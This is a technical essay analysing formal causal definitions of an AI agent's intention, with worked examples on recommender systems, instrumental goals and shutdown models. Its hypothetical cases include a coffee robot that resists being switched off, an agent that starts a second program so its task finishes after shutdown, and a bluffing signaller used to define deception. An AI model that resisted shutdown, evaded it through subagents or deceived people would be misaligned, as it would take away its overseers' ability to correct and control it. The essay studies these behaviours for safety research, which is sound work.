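Ward and colleagues extend the objection with their example of a recommender system that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. They add a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system scores highly when this happens, but none of its actions can cause the user to fall asleep.

For example, suppose the system's utility is the number of hours the app plays. The user is awake and likes comedy with probability 0.4, is awake and likes drama with probability 0.4, and falls asleep with probability 0.2. A user who is awake watches for one hour if the content is addictive or matches their taste, and otherwise leaves at once. If the user is asleep, the app plays for five hours whatever the content. The system always shows addictive content, which has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The only alternative in the reference set is to always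 show comedy, which has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0 + 1 = 1.4.

The system intends to affect the viewing time, because showing comedy would be worth 1.8 if the viewing time were the same as with addictive content. Five hours is the best possible viewing time, so under Definition 4.8 the system intends to bring about five hours of viewing, which happens only when the user falls asleep. It does not intend to bring about one hour of viewing, although it prefers addictive content to comedy only because addictive content might get an extra user to watch for an hour.

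Here the definition wrongly attributes to the agent an intention to bring about something it knows it cannot influence, and misses the outcome that explains its choice. Both errors occur because clause (a) tests whether influence over a variable matters to the agent, but clause (c) then ranks the variable's values, including any the agent had no influence over.

### One outcome, several reasons, many settings

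Ward and colleagues build their own definition in three informal steps. The simplest version applies the guarantee test to an outcome, such as "the patient survives", instead of a variable, such as "whether the patient survives".

Their example is a robotic surgeon that removes brain tumours. The patient has a low chance of surviving the surgery and no chance without it. If the patient survives, the robot intended that outcome, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient had been certain to survive anyway. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery does not make withholding surgery any better. The robot also would not intend the death of a patient who could have lived without surgery, because guaranteeing that this patient would die without it would make withholding surgery worse, and so could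 not remove the robot's reason to operate.

The next version handles agents that act for several reasons. For example, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to donate. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about. As in Definition 4.4, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set.

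Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to Alice and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping the money would be worth 4 if one benefit were guaranteed and 8 if two were, so every pair of benefits is a minimal set. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to a pair. She does not intend the newsletter, since no minimal set includes it.

Ward and colleagues say that the larger sets are needed because a single reason may be too weak to make the agent act. But as with Louis and his two victims, the larger sets are needed only when the agent has more than enough reason to act. If the donation cost 11, donating would be worth only 1, and Alice would not donate if any one of the benefits were guaranteed anyway.

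The final version adds random settings. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or to the west. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east in settings where the mines are in the east, and west in settings where they are in the west. Sometimes the signal fails to arrive, and a submarine that hears nothing picks a direction at random. If it picks the direction of the mines, the spy gets the desired result but did not intentionally cause it. To exclude such lucky results, Ward and colleagues require the set of settings to be minimal too. A setting belongs in the set only if the test would fail without it.

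### Guaranteeing an outcome only some of the time

The spy example calls for an intervention that guarantees an outcome in some settings and leaves it alone in others. Ward and colleagues call this a contextual intervention. For a variable Y and a set of settings w, it replaces Y's equation with a rule in two parts:

- If the actual setting is in w, Y takes the value that the intervention gives it.
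- If the actual setting is not in w, Y follows its usual equation.

We already used one in the garden example, when we guaranteed green grass only on dry days to test whether Mr Jones intended it. We didn't need to guarantee anything on wet days, because the grass would be green whatever he did. So he intentionally causes the grass to be green on dry days but not on wet ones.

A contextual intervention can make a variable depend on background factors that do not normally affect it directly. This is harmless because the definition uses the intervention to identify the agent's reasons, and nobody has to be able to carry it out.

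### Definition 6, clause by clause

Suppose an agent follows a policy π but could have followed any policy in a reference set REF(π). Let EU(π) be the expected utility of π. Let Y be a set of variables, each with its own set of settings, and let W be the collection of these sets. Then EU(π′, Y from π in W) is the expected utility of an alternative policy π′ when a contextual intervention gives each variable in Y the value it would have had under π, but only in that variable's own settings.

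The agent intentionally causes the values of some variables O in a setting e if:

1. O is part of some set Y, and e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, Y from π in W) for some alternative π′ in REF(π).
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

Clause 1 allows an outcome to be one of several reasons. It also gives each variable a separate set of settings, because an agent may act for the sake of one outcome in some circumstances and another in others. Clause 2 is the guarantee test. Clause 3 removes side effects, as before, and also settings where the agent's choice did not matter. All the probabilities and utilities come from the agent's model.

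The example of the sleeping user shows how the clauses work together. Showing addictive content has an expected utility of 1.8. The table gives the expected utility of always showing comedy when the viewing time in certain settings is held at what it would have been with addictive content.

| Settings in which viewing time is held fixed | Utility of always showing comedy | At least 1.8? |
|---|---|---|
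| None | 1.4 | No |
| Awake, likes comedy | 1.4 | No |
| Awake, likes drama | 1.8 | Yes |
| Asleep | 1.4 | No |
| Awake, likes drama; asleep | 1.8 | Yes |

The smallest set of settings that passes contains only the drama fan. Adding the sleeping user makes no difference to the utility, so clause 3 rules out the last row. Under Definition 6, the system intentionally causes the drama fan to watch for an hour but does not intentionally cause the app to play for five hours while the user sleeps. These results correct both errors in Definition 4.8.

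The system also does not intentionally cause the comedy fan to watch, because the alternative policy would have kept this user watching anyway. If the alternative is instead to always show drama, the system intentionally causes the comedy fan to watch, but not the drama fan. If both alternatives are in the reference set, the system intentionally causes both fans to watch, though a different alternative satisfies clause 2 for each. The system does not intentionally cause the sleeping user's five hours of play under any choice of alternatives, because the app plays that long under every policy.

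### When the outcome does not happen

Definitions 4.8 and 6 give different results when an agent fails. Under Definition 4.8, the doctor whose patient dies still intended to bring about the patient's survival. Under Definition 6, an agent can intentionally cause only what actually happens in a setting, so the doctor does not intentionally cause survival in the setting where the patient dies.

Another of Ashton's requirements is that intent should not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say that their definition satisfies it because the definition depends on the agent's model and not on reality. That is right if we ask whether the agent intentionally causes the outcome in any setting it considered possible, not only in the one that occurred. An assassin who misses did not intentionally cause a death, but the assassin's model contains settings in which the bullet hits, and in those settings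 the assassin intentionally causes a death. The definition can therefore describe an attempt.

The same idea connects Definition 6 to Definition 4.4. Ward and colleagues show that if an agent intends to affect a variable, there is at least one setting in which it intentionally causes that variable's value. One can start by holding the variable fixed in every setting, which passes the guarantee test, and then remove settings until removing another would fail the test. At least one setting must remain, because otherwise the variable would have been unnecessary.

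But removing settings can go too far. The operation with a 60% chance of remission and a 1% chance of a cure has an expected utility of 6 + 0.2 − 1 = 5.2. Withholding surgery has an expected utility of 6 if the patients who would have gone into remission do so anyway, so the remission settings pass on their own and the cure settings can be removed. The cure settings add only 0.2, so they would not pass alone. By this definition, a doctor who cures the patient did not intentionally cause the cure.

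Definition 4.8 selected only the cure, and Definition 6 selects only the remission, but surely the doctor intended whichever of them occurred. The factory owner example had the same problem, but with minor benefits instead of rare settings. The cure would count as intended if operating reduced the doctor's utility by less than 0.2 or by at least 6, but not by an amount in between. A modeller could avoid this result by treating remission and cure as one good outcome with one background cause, but then the verdict would depend on how finely the modeller divides the settings.

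### Some alternative, or the best one

Definition 4.4 uses the best alternative in the reference set, whereas Definition 6 requires only that the inequality hold for some alternative. The third clause of Definition 6 is ambiguous about whether smaller sets must fail against that same alternative or against all of them. The natural reading of the inequality is that they must fail against the same one, and Ward and colleagues follow this reading in their proofs.

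On this reading, a tie with one alternative no longer removes every intention. The thirsty person with two identical bottles of water intends nothing relative to taking the other bottle. But quenching the thirst is a minimal set relative to not drinking, and one such alternative is enough for the person to intend it. Similarly, adding the taste-matching policy to the recommender's reference set does not cancel the intentions that come from comparing addictive content with constant comedy. The system intends nothing only if taste-matching is the sole alternative. An agent that chooses badly by its own standards can also have intentions, because we can compare its choice with something worse.

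The change also lets a single rule, comparing the agent's choice with every alternative, cover all three examples that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had used to argue for choosing the reference set case by case. Under Definition 4.4, this rule implied that Daniel the philanthropist intended to support schools but not clinics. Under Definition 6 he intends to support both, because the schools and clinics together are a minimal set relative to doing nothing, and the existence of program 2 does not affect this. The rule also gives the intuitive answers about the clean shoes and the two jobs.

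The drawback is that adding an alternative can create intentions but never remove them. Suppose the person at the trolley switch could have pulled the lever and also thrown away a good hat. Relative to that alternative, keeping the hat is a minimal set, so the person counts as having pulled the lever and kept the hat on with the intention of keeping the hat. Definition 4.4 gives the same odd result if the reference set includes the hat-throwing option, so someone still has to decide which alternatives are worth considering.

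When an agent has only two options, the best alternative is the only alternative, so the two forms agree. In that case, a tie still means the agent intends nothing.

### Intending only what one can cause

Ashton holds that a football spectator cannot intend a result without believing that some available action would affect it. Definition 4.8 violates this requirement, as the example of the sleeping user shows. Ward and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7 that Definition 6 meets it. Under that definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model.

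"Actual cause" is a technical term from Halpern's work on causation. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and a different decision would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed handles cases with a backup cause. In a standard example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repeat, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she did not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

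The proof of Theorem 7 relies on minimality. Suppose an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, but the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome there. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would then change nothing, so the test would still pass without that setting. This contradicts clause 3. The alternative policy must therefore have produced a different outcome, which means the agent's decision affected the outcome. Ward and colleagues use a similar argument to show that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility.

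From this they derive Corollary 8, which says that if an outcome in some setting is the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it there. The corollary excludes the five hours of viewing by the sleeping user. (The published conference version numbers these results 10 and 11.)

The argument overlooks the other members of the minimal set. Suppose Suzy gains 10 units of utility if the bottle breaks, loses 1 if she throws, and loses 3 if Billy throws, because he tends to hit windows. Throwing gives her a utility of 9. The table shows what her utility would be if she didn't throw but various results of her throw were guaranteed.

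| Results held as they are when Suzy throws | Utility of not throwing |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| The bottle shatters | 7 |
| Billy does not throw | 0 |
| The bottle shatters and Billy does not throw | 10 |

Only the last row reaches 9, so the two outcomes form a minimal set. Under Definition 6, Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to shatter, although it would have shattered whatever she did. Corollary 8 is therefore false as stated. Guaranteeing that the bottle shatters is pointless by itself, but matters once we also guarantee that Billy stays out of it.

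Theorem 7 holds if we keep the rest of the minimal set at its actual values when we ask whether the alternative would have changed the outcome. The same minimality argument shows that it would have. Actual causation requires only this, and Suzy's throw meets the requirement. The corollary should then say that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that its decision could not have changed even with other variables held fixed. This version still excludes the sleeping user.

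Definition 6 seems right about Suzy, who threw the rock to break the bottle without Billy's help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly say that a man who poisons his victim intended to kill, even if he was certain that someone else would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot the victim.

The theorem concerns only the agent's own model, which may be wrong. A football fan who believes that wearing a lucky scarf helps the team to win has a model in which the scarf affects the result. If the team wins, the fan can count as having intentionally caused the win in that model, though the scarf did nothing. This fits the law on attempts. Ashton notes that under the United Kingdom's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people can intend something impossible if they believe it to be possible.

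### Intending another agent's decision

Definition 6 covers a single agent, but in 2023 Ward, Everitt and others had already defined intention for several agents, as part of a definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) summarises their definition of intention. It uses a structural causal game, which resembles a SCIM but gives each agent its own decisions and utilities. An agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. This is the guarantee test again. The main difference is that an intended outcome can be another agent's decision.

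Their example is a war game with a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees which it does and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

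In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller is therefore bluffing. The honest alternative is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The table shows the signaller's utility, calculated from these payoffs.

| Signaller's type | Always defend | Honest policy | Honest policy, if the target never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (probability 0.9) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
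| Weak (probability 0.1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected utility | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Bluffing beats honesty by 0.1, but honesty would be better if the target were certain not to attack. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the signaller intends to cause the target not to attack. With the honest policy as the reference, Definition 6 would limit this conclusion to the setting where the signaller is weak. A strong signaller would have avoided an attack by being honest, so guaranteeing that the target won't attack changes the value of honesty only when the signaller is weak.

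Under the 2023 definition of deception, which uses this kind of intention, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. The weak signaller meets all three conditions, because the target believes that the signaller is strong. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the same definition to decide which research projects their proposed safety rules for work on deceptive AI should cover. Whether a project needs safeguards would then depend partly on whether its system intentionally causes someone else's decision or only happens to influence it.

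## Instrumental goals: means, ends and incentives

Agents often bring about outcomes they do not value for their own sake. The spy in the submarine example does not care about compass directions, but intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east. AI safety researchers call such outcomes instrumental goals, and some are dangerous. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the worst case as a system with an incentive to ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions so that it can keep pursuing a badly specified goal. Such a system need not value staying on for its own sake, so a definition of intention that covered only final goals would miss this behaviour.

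### The coffee robot

Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, it has to get beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. They conclude that the robot intends all three steps, because it could leave any step out of its plan if that step were going to happen anyway.

This argument requires an alternative policy that omits the step. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, the effort of each step subtracts 1, and somebody is certain to reach for the switch. The full plan is then worth 7.

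| Alternative policy | Utility as it stands | Outcomes guaranteed | Utility with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything except get beans | −2 | The robot has beans | 8 |
| Do everything except operate the machine | −2 | The machine runs | 8 |
| Do everything except resist switch-off | −2 | The robot stays on | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | All three | 10 |

A policy that omits one step wastes effort on the other two, but it beats the full plan once an intervention supplies the missing step, so each step is a minimal set by itself. If the only alternative were to do everything except get beans, the robot would not count as intending to operate the machine or to stay on, since it does both under either policy. When the alternative is to do nothing, all three steps together form a minimal set, because supplying only one or two of them would not produce any coffee. The coffee is a minimal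 set relative to any of the four alternatives.

Definition 6 also implies that if somebody reaches for the switch on only one day in five, the robot intentionally stays on only on those days, because on the other days it would stay on regardless of its policy.

### What separate control would be worth

Before Ward and colleagues defined intention, researchers formalised instrumental goals without mentioning an agent's reasons. An early attempt used the value of control, which is how much an agent would gain if it could set a variable however it liked. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that this definition includes outcomes the agent cannot achieve. A chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, but no move forces a resignation. They proposed a narrower concept, which Everitt and colleagues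 renamed the instrumental control incentive (ICI) in 2021.

Let π* be an optimal policy, and let EU(π*, X from d) be its expected utility when an intervention gives the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy, there is something the agent might observe and some decision d for which:

EU(π*) ≠ EU(π*, X from d)

Both sides are expected utilities given that observation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by splitting the decision into two copies. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second has all the remaining effects. There is an ICI on X if the first copy affects utility. For the coffee robot, we can set the copy that acts through the beans to "don't get any" and leave the other unchanged. The robot then makes the same effort but produces no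 coffee, and its utility falls from 7 to −3, so there is an ICI on the beans.

The guarantee test does the reverse, changing the policy and holding the variable fixed. An ICI therefore shows that the effect through X changes utility, for better or worse. Passing the guarantee test shows that, with the outcomes held fixed, the agent's policy is no better than the alternative.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on something it does not intend. When Mr Jones waters his lawn on dry days, he gets green grass and a water bill, for a utility of 0.8. If he could control the bill separately, he would have green grass and no bill, for a utility of 1. He therefore has an ICI on the bill, but he does not intend to receive one. In the basic trolley case, there is likewise an ICI on the death of the one person, which the agent does not intend. There is also an ICI on task completion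 in the shutdown model.

Conversely, an agent can intend something without having an ICI on it. Suppose the coffee robot can get beans from a cupboard or a shop with equal effort, and it goes to the shop. It intends the visit, because it could skip that step if the visit were guaranteed. But taking beans from the cupboard is also optimal, and under that policy a visit to the shop would make no difference. An ICI must exist under every optimal policy, so the robot has no ICI on the visit.

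These differences follow from what each concept describes. An ICI is a property of a decision problem, so an analyst can look for one before any agent has acted. An intention belongs to an agent that has chosen a policy, possibly a bad one, for certain reasons. Carey also defines a broader category, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on its environment, whether instrumental or a side effect. Starace and colleagues apply the definition of intention to an algorithm's architecture, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for that architecture. This seems to describe the designers' reasons, which may differ from a trained system's reasons for choosing its policy.

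### Paths in the diagram

A causal diagram is sometimes enough to rule out an intention, even when the utilities and probabilities are unknown. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) runs from its decision, through the variable concerned, to its utility. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that the same criterion applies to instrumental control incentives (ICIs).

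Carey and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so there can be an ICI on both. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision has no effect on illness, so the diagram rules out an ICI on illness.

In the full version of their paper, Ward and colleagues prove the criterion for intention in two parts. Theorem 10, the soundness theorem, states that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the path exists. The proof uses minimality:

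- If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing, so no minimal set can include it.
- If no path leads from the variable to the agent's utility, guaranteeing its value cannot make an alternative any better. Again, no minimal set can include it.

This argument avoids the problem with Corollary 8, which arose because Suzy's decision had two paths to the bottle, one of them through Billy. If a decision has no path to a variable, holding other variables fixed cannot create one.

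Theorem 11, the completeness theorem, states that any diagram with such a path has a model in which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of the variable. The proof constructs a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so a high decision produces a high utility and a low decision a low one. Any other utilities are constant. The agent chooses the high decision, and every alternative in the reference set is low. If the variable were guaranteed to be high, an alternative would also achieve the highest utility, so the agent intends the high value.

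Completeness means that no stricter test could work from the diagram alone. It does not make a path evidence of an intention, because every diagram with a path also fits models in which the agent intends nothing, such as one where its utility is constant. Even when the agent has intentions, a variable on a path can be a side effect, as Mr Jones's bill is.

The diagram alone can show that an agent did not intend a harm if the agent is indifferent to it, but not if the agent regrets it. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob doesn't care about the car, it has no path to his utility, which proves that he did not intend to destroy it. If he likes Alice, and losing her car is worth −2 to him while the insurance is worth 10, the car has a path to his utility and the diagram no longer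 settles the matter. The guarantee test still shows that he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Starting the fire would then be worth 8 to him, compared with −2 for leaving the garage alone.

Ward and colleagues regard the shared criterion as a key result and take it to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. This seems too strong, because the theorems show only that ICIs and intentions are possible in the same diagrams. The examples of the bill and the trip to the shop show that the two need not occur together in a particular model. The coffee robot is better evidence for the correspondence, because the definition directly identifies the means in that example.

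The criterion also depends on there being a single agent. The post by Everitt and colleagues describes a system with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the action to that score through the resulting state of the world. The criterion therefore implies that the actor cannot have an ICI on the state. But the critic learns to predict the reward that the state will bring, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

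### Must an agent intend the means?

Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent include means-end consistency, which means that an agent that directly intends a result must also directly intend any intermediate results necessary to achieve it. Ashton kept the definitions semi-formal so that they wouldn't be tied to a particular kind of AI or causal model. This leaves open whose model determines which intermediate results are necessary.

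The question matters for systems with no obvious model of their own. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions score well without learning to predict what they will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) accepts means-end consistency, citing Bratman, but points out that such an agent cannot work out the intermediate steps itself, so an observer has to do the causal analysis. It argues that this would be an unsatisfactory reason to deny that the agent has intentions. If so, the observer's model has to be used in place of the agent's, and the agent's intended means will depend on how well the observer understands the environment.

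Means-end consistency can fail even when the model is agreed. Ward and colleagues say their definition satisfies it, and the coffee robot example supports this claim. But the robot could leave out one step at a time, which not every agent can do.

A person with toothache has a dentist who is an old friend. Having the tooth out causes pain worth −9 but leads to a cure worth 10. Seeing the friend is worth 5 and the journey is worth −2. Going to the dentist is therefore worth 4, and the only alternative is to stay at home.

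| Outcomes guaranteed | Utility of staying at home | At least 4? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The extraction | 1 | No |
| The cure | 10 | Yes |
| Seeing the friend | 5 | Yes |
| The extraction and seeing the friend | 6 | Yes |

The cure and the friend's company are each a minimal set. The extraction fails the test on its own, because the patient would still make the journey to see the friend. It passes when combined with the friend's company, but that pair is not minimal because the friend's company passes alone. Under both Definition 4.4 and Definition 6, the patient therefore goes to the dentist intending to be cured but not to have the tooth out, even though the extraction is the only way to get the cure.

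The definitions give the right answer if the patient can also visit the dentist and refuse treatment. That option is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and guaranteeing the extraction raises it to 4, so the extraction becomes a minimal set. More generally, suppose an alternative omits a single step and loses only what that step leads to. Guaranteeing the step restores that loss, making the alternative at least as good as the original plan. If the alternative was worse before, the agent intends the step. Ward and colleagues' claim therefore holds when the reference set contains such an alternative for every necessary step. If the agent can only accept or reject the whole plan, the definition may fail to count a means as intended.

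### The student who gets a job

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a different failure, in an example they credit to Sander Beckers. A student can study for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. Studying leads to good grades, which lead to a job, and the grades and the job each add 10. Studying therefore has a total utility of 19, and not studying has a utility of 0. Either benefit alone would have been reason enough to study, and it seems obvious that the student intends both.

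| Outcomes guaranteed | Utility of not studying | At least 19? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The job | 10 | No |
| Good grades | 20 | Yes |
| Good grades and the job | 20 | Yes |

Good grades alone satisfy the condition because they also lead to the job. The job alone does not, since the student would still study for the grades, and adding the job to the grades is unnecessary. By Definition 4.4, the student intends to affect the grades but not the job. Definition 6 gives the same result if the model has a single utility variable, because its inequality requires the same calculation when there is only one setting and one alternative.

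The student intends the means but not one of the ends, so this does not violate means-end consistency. This happens because of the arrow from grades to job. If studying produced the grades and the job separately, neither alone would bring the utility to 19, so the pair would be a minimal set and the student would intend both. The result also depends on the cost of studying. At a cost of 12, studying would be worth 8, and the job alone would make not studying better, so the student would intend to get the job. Even at a cost of 1, there is an ICI on the job, because losing it while keeping the grades would reduce the student's utility from 19 to 9.

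Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and moving the 10 units of utility from the grades to this feeling. Not studying would then be worth 20 if both the feeling and the job were guaranteed, but only 10 if just one of them were. The feeling and the job form a minimal set, and the grades still meet the definition on their own, so the student intends all three. They say that the new variable separates the means (getting good grades) from the end (the feeling).

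This is a better model for a student who wants good grades only for the feeling. But the repair works only if nearly all the value of the grades moves to the new variable, so the feeling has to be worth at least 9. If the feeling is worth 6 and the grades themselves are still worth 4, guaranteeing the feeling and the job makes not studying worth only 16, and the student again does not intend to get the job. A student who simply values good grades would count as intending to get the job only if we invented a feeling for them, which suggests that the definition is at fault, not the original model.

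Definition 6 allows utility variables to belong to minimal sets, which is a less artificial repair. Suppose the model has one utility variable for the grades and another for the job. Not studying is worth 20 if the job and the utility from the grades are both held at the values they have when the student studies, but 10 if only one of them is. The pair is a minimal set, so the student intends to get the job. The only change is in how the modeller records the utility, since the student's beliefs, preferences and options are the same as before.

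A modeller could adopt the rule that each thing an agent values separately gets its own utility variable. This gives the right answer about the student and removes an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't help with the dentist's patient. No minimal set includes the extraction, even with separate utility variables for the pain, the cure, the friend's company and the journey.

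## Whether an agent that accepts shutdown intends its task to fail

Like the coffee robot, any agent that values only its task will resist being switched off. In the shutdown model, if the agent's utility is 10T, carrying on is worth 10 and complying is worth 0. An agent that complies must therefore have some other reason, and what it intends depends on that reason. It may lose utility by defying the command, its reward may no longer depend on the task, it may have learned from the command that finishing would do harm, or it may value stopping.

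All these agents behave identically. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an agent obedient if it is certain to shut down when an intervention makes the human request it, so they all qualify. They chose a behavioural definition partly because it is easy to test. They point out that an earlier, informal account of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) also forbids the agent to *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Formalising that account directly would probably require a formal definition of intention.

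Neither Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner nor Ward and colleagues applied their definitions to an agent that accepts shutdown, so the results for the shutdown model are calculations from their definitions, not published findings. The model has one setting, and the only alternative to complying is to carry on, so the calculations are short and Definitions 4.4 and 6 require the same sums. Definition 4.8 adds nothing, because complying fixes every variable (S = 1, T = 0 and V = 0).

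### An agent that loses utility by defying

Suppose U = 10T − 100V, so finishing the task adds 10 to the agent's utility and defying the command subtracts 100. Complying gives 0 and carrying on gives 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent complies. The table shows the utility of carrying on if an intervention guaranteed various results of complying.

| Results guaranteed | Utility of carrying on | At least 0? |
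|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 100 = −90 | No |
| Shutdown (S = 1) | 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes |
| No defiance (V = 0) | 10 − 0 = 10 | Yes |
| Task failure (T = 0) | 0 − 100 = −100 | No |
| Task failure and no defiance | 0 − 0 = 0 | Yes |

Shutdown and non-defiance are each a minimal set. Task failure does not meet the condition alone, and non-defiance meets it without task failure. The agent therefore intends to shut down and to avoid defying its operator, and the failure of its task is a side effect.

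This does not depend on the numbers. If task failure is guaranteed, the agent loses the only thing it would gain by carrying on, so carrying on can only become less attractive. The same is true when other outcomes are also guaranteed, so no minimal set can include task failure while the agent values the task.

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) give an everyday parallel in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*. A boy spends his lunch money on a toy aeroplane, knowing that he will be hungry all afternoon. He wants the fun of playing with the plane, and his hunger is a side effect. Most choices involve giving something up, and it would be strange if people intended every such loss.

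The agent knows that shutdown and task failure go together, since each option brings either both or neither. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) lists several principles that logics of intention may impose under the standard approach, which represents attitudes using possible worlds. Under one of these principles, an agent that intends something also intends whatever is necessarily equivalent to it. If we treat the links in the shutdown model as necessary, this principle implies that an agent that intends to shut down also intends its task to fail. The causal definitions avoid this conclusion because an intervention can change T without changing S.

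The diagram alone cannot show whether the agent intends its task to fail, because the answer also depends on the utilities. A path runs from D through S and T to the agent's utility, so the path criterion permits such an intention. Bob's regret about Alice's car likewise led the criterion to permit an intention.

The agent also has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on T, because it would get 10 instead of 0 if it could comply and separately set T to 1, so that the job got done after it shut down. Suppose it could start a second program to finish the job, which would reduce its utility by 1, and its utility function did not count this as defiance. The agent would start the program, because it would then get 9 instead of 0. Carey and Everitt guard against this by counting a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have shut down too. An engineer could have anticipated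 the second program from the ICI, but not from the fact that the complying agent does not intend its task to fail.

### An agent that no longer values the task

An engineer could instead make the reward depend only on obedience once the command arrives, by setting U = −100V. Complying is then worth 0 and carrying on is worth −100. If task failure were guaranteed, carrying on would still be worth −100, but if either shutdown or non-defiance were guaranteed, it would be worth 0. So the agent again intends to shut down and to avoid defiance, but does not intend its task to fail.

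Here the diagram is enough, because T has no path to the agent's utility and therefore no ICI. The agent has no motive to start a second program, but also none to leave the half-moved files in a usable state. It foresees the failure as clearly as an agent that values the task, but would not give up any utility to prevent it.

### An agent that learns that finishing would do harm

Now suppose the agent treats the command as information. It infers that the operator has found a security flaw in the new server, so moving the rest of the files would do harm. Let U = −10T. Complying then has utility 0 and carrying on has utility −10. If task failure were guaranteed, carrying on would also have utility 0, so the agent intends the failure. It also intends to shut down, as the means to that failure. If non-defiance were guaranteed, carrying on would still have utility −10, so the agent does not intend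 to avoid defiance.

The operator wants the task left unfinished, so "failure" is an awkward word for this outcome. An agent can therefore intend it without being disloyal.

The agent can even intend the failure while regretting it. Suppose finishing is still worth 10 to the agent, but would expose customers' data, which is worth −20. Carrying on is then worth 10 − 20 = −10. If the task were guaranteed to fail, no data would be exposed and carrying on would be worth 0, so the agent still intends the failure. It also intends to prevent the exposure, since carrying on without exposure would be worth 10.

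Finnis and colleagues describe a spy who kills a house guest to keep her quiet, although he is fond of her company and disgusted with himself. He still intends her death, because it is his chosen means. The agent protecting the data is in a similar position. The agent that avoided defiance also lost 10 when its task failed, but the failure did not help it obey.

The result for U = −10T depends on a tie, since carrying on with the failure guaranteed is as good as complying. In the conference version of Definition 4.4, which requires the alternative to be strictly better, this agent intends nothing. A small penalty for complying, such as 0.1 for closing the open files, breaks the tie. Complying is then worth −0.1, and the agent intends the failure under either version.

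### The off-switch game

An agent may have to decide whether to accept shutdown before it knows whether its task is harmful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off. The human knows whether the plan is good and approves it only if it is.

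Suppose the task is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected utilities are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Waiting helps only if the human's choice carries information about the plan. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of whether the plan was good, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act at once.

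Under Definition 6, the robot intentionally causes the task to stay undone in the settings where the human objects, because if the task were guaranteed to stay undone there, acting at once would be worth 6, the same as waiting. The robot also intentionally causes the task to be completed in the settings where the human approves, because guaranteeing completion there would raise the value of switching off from 0 to 6, again matching waiting. Both results seem right, because the robot waits in order to do the task if it is good and leave it undone if it is bad.

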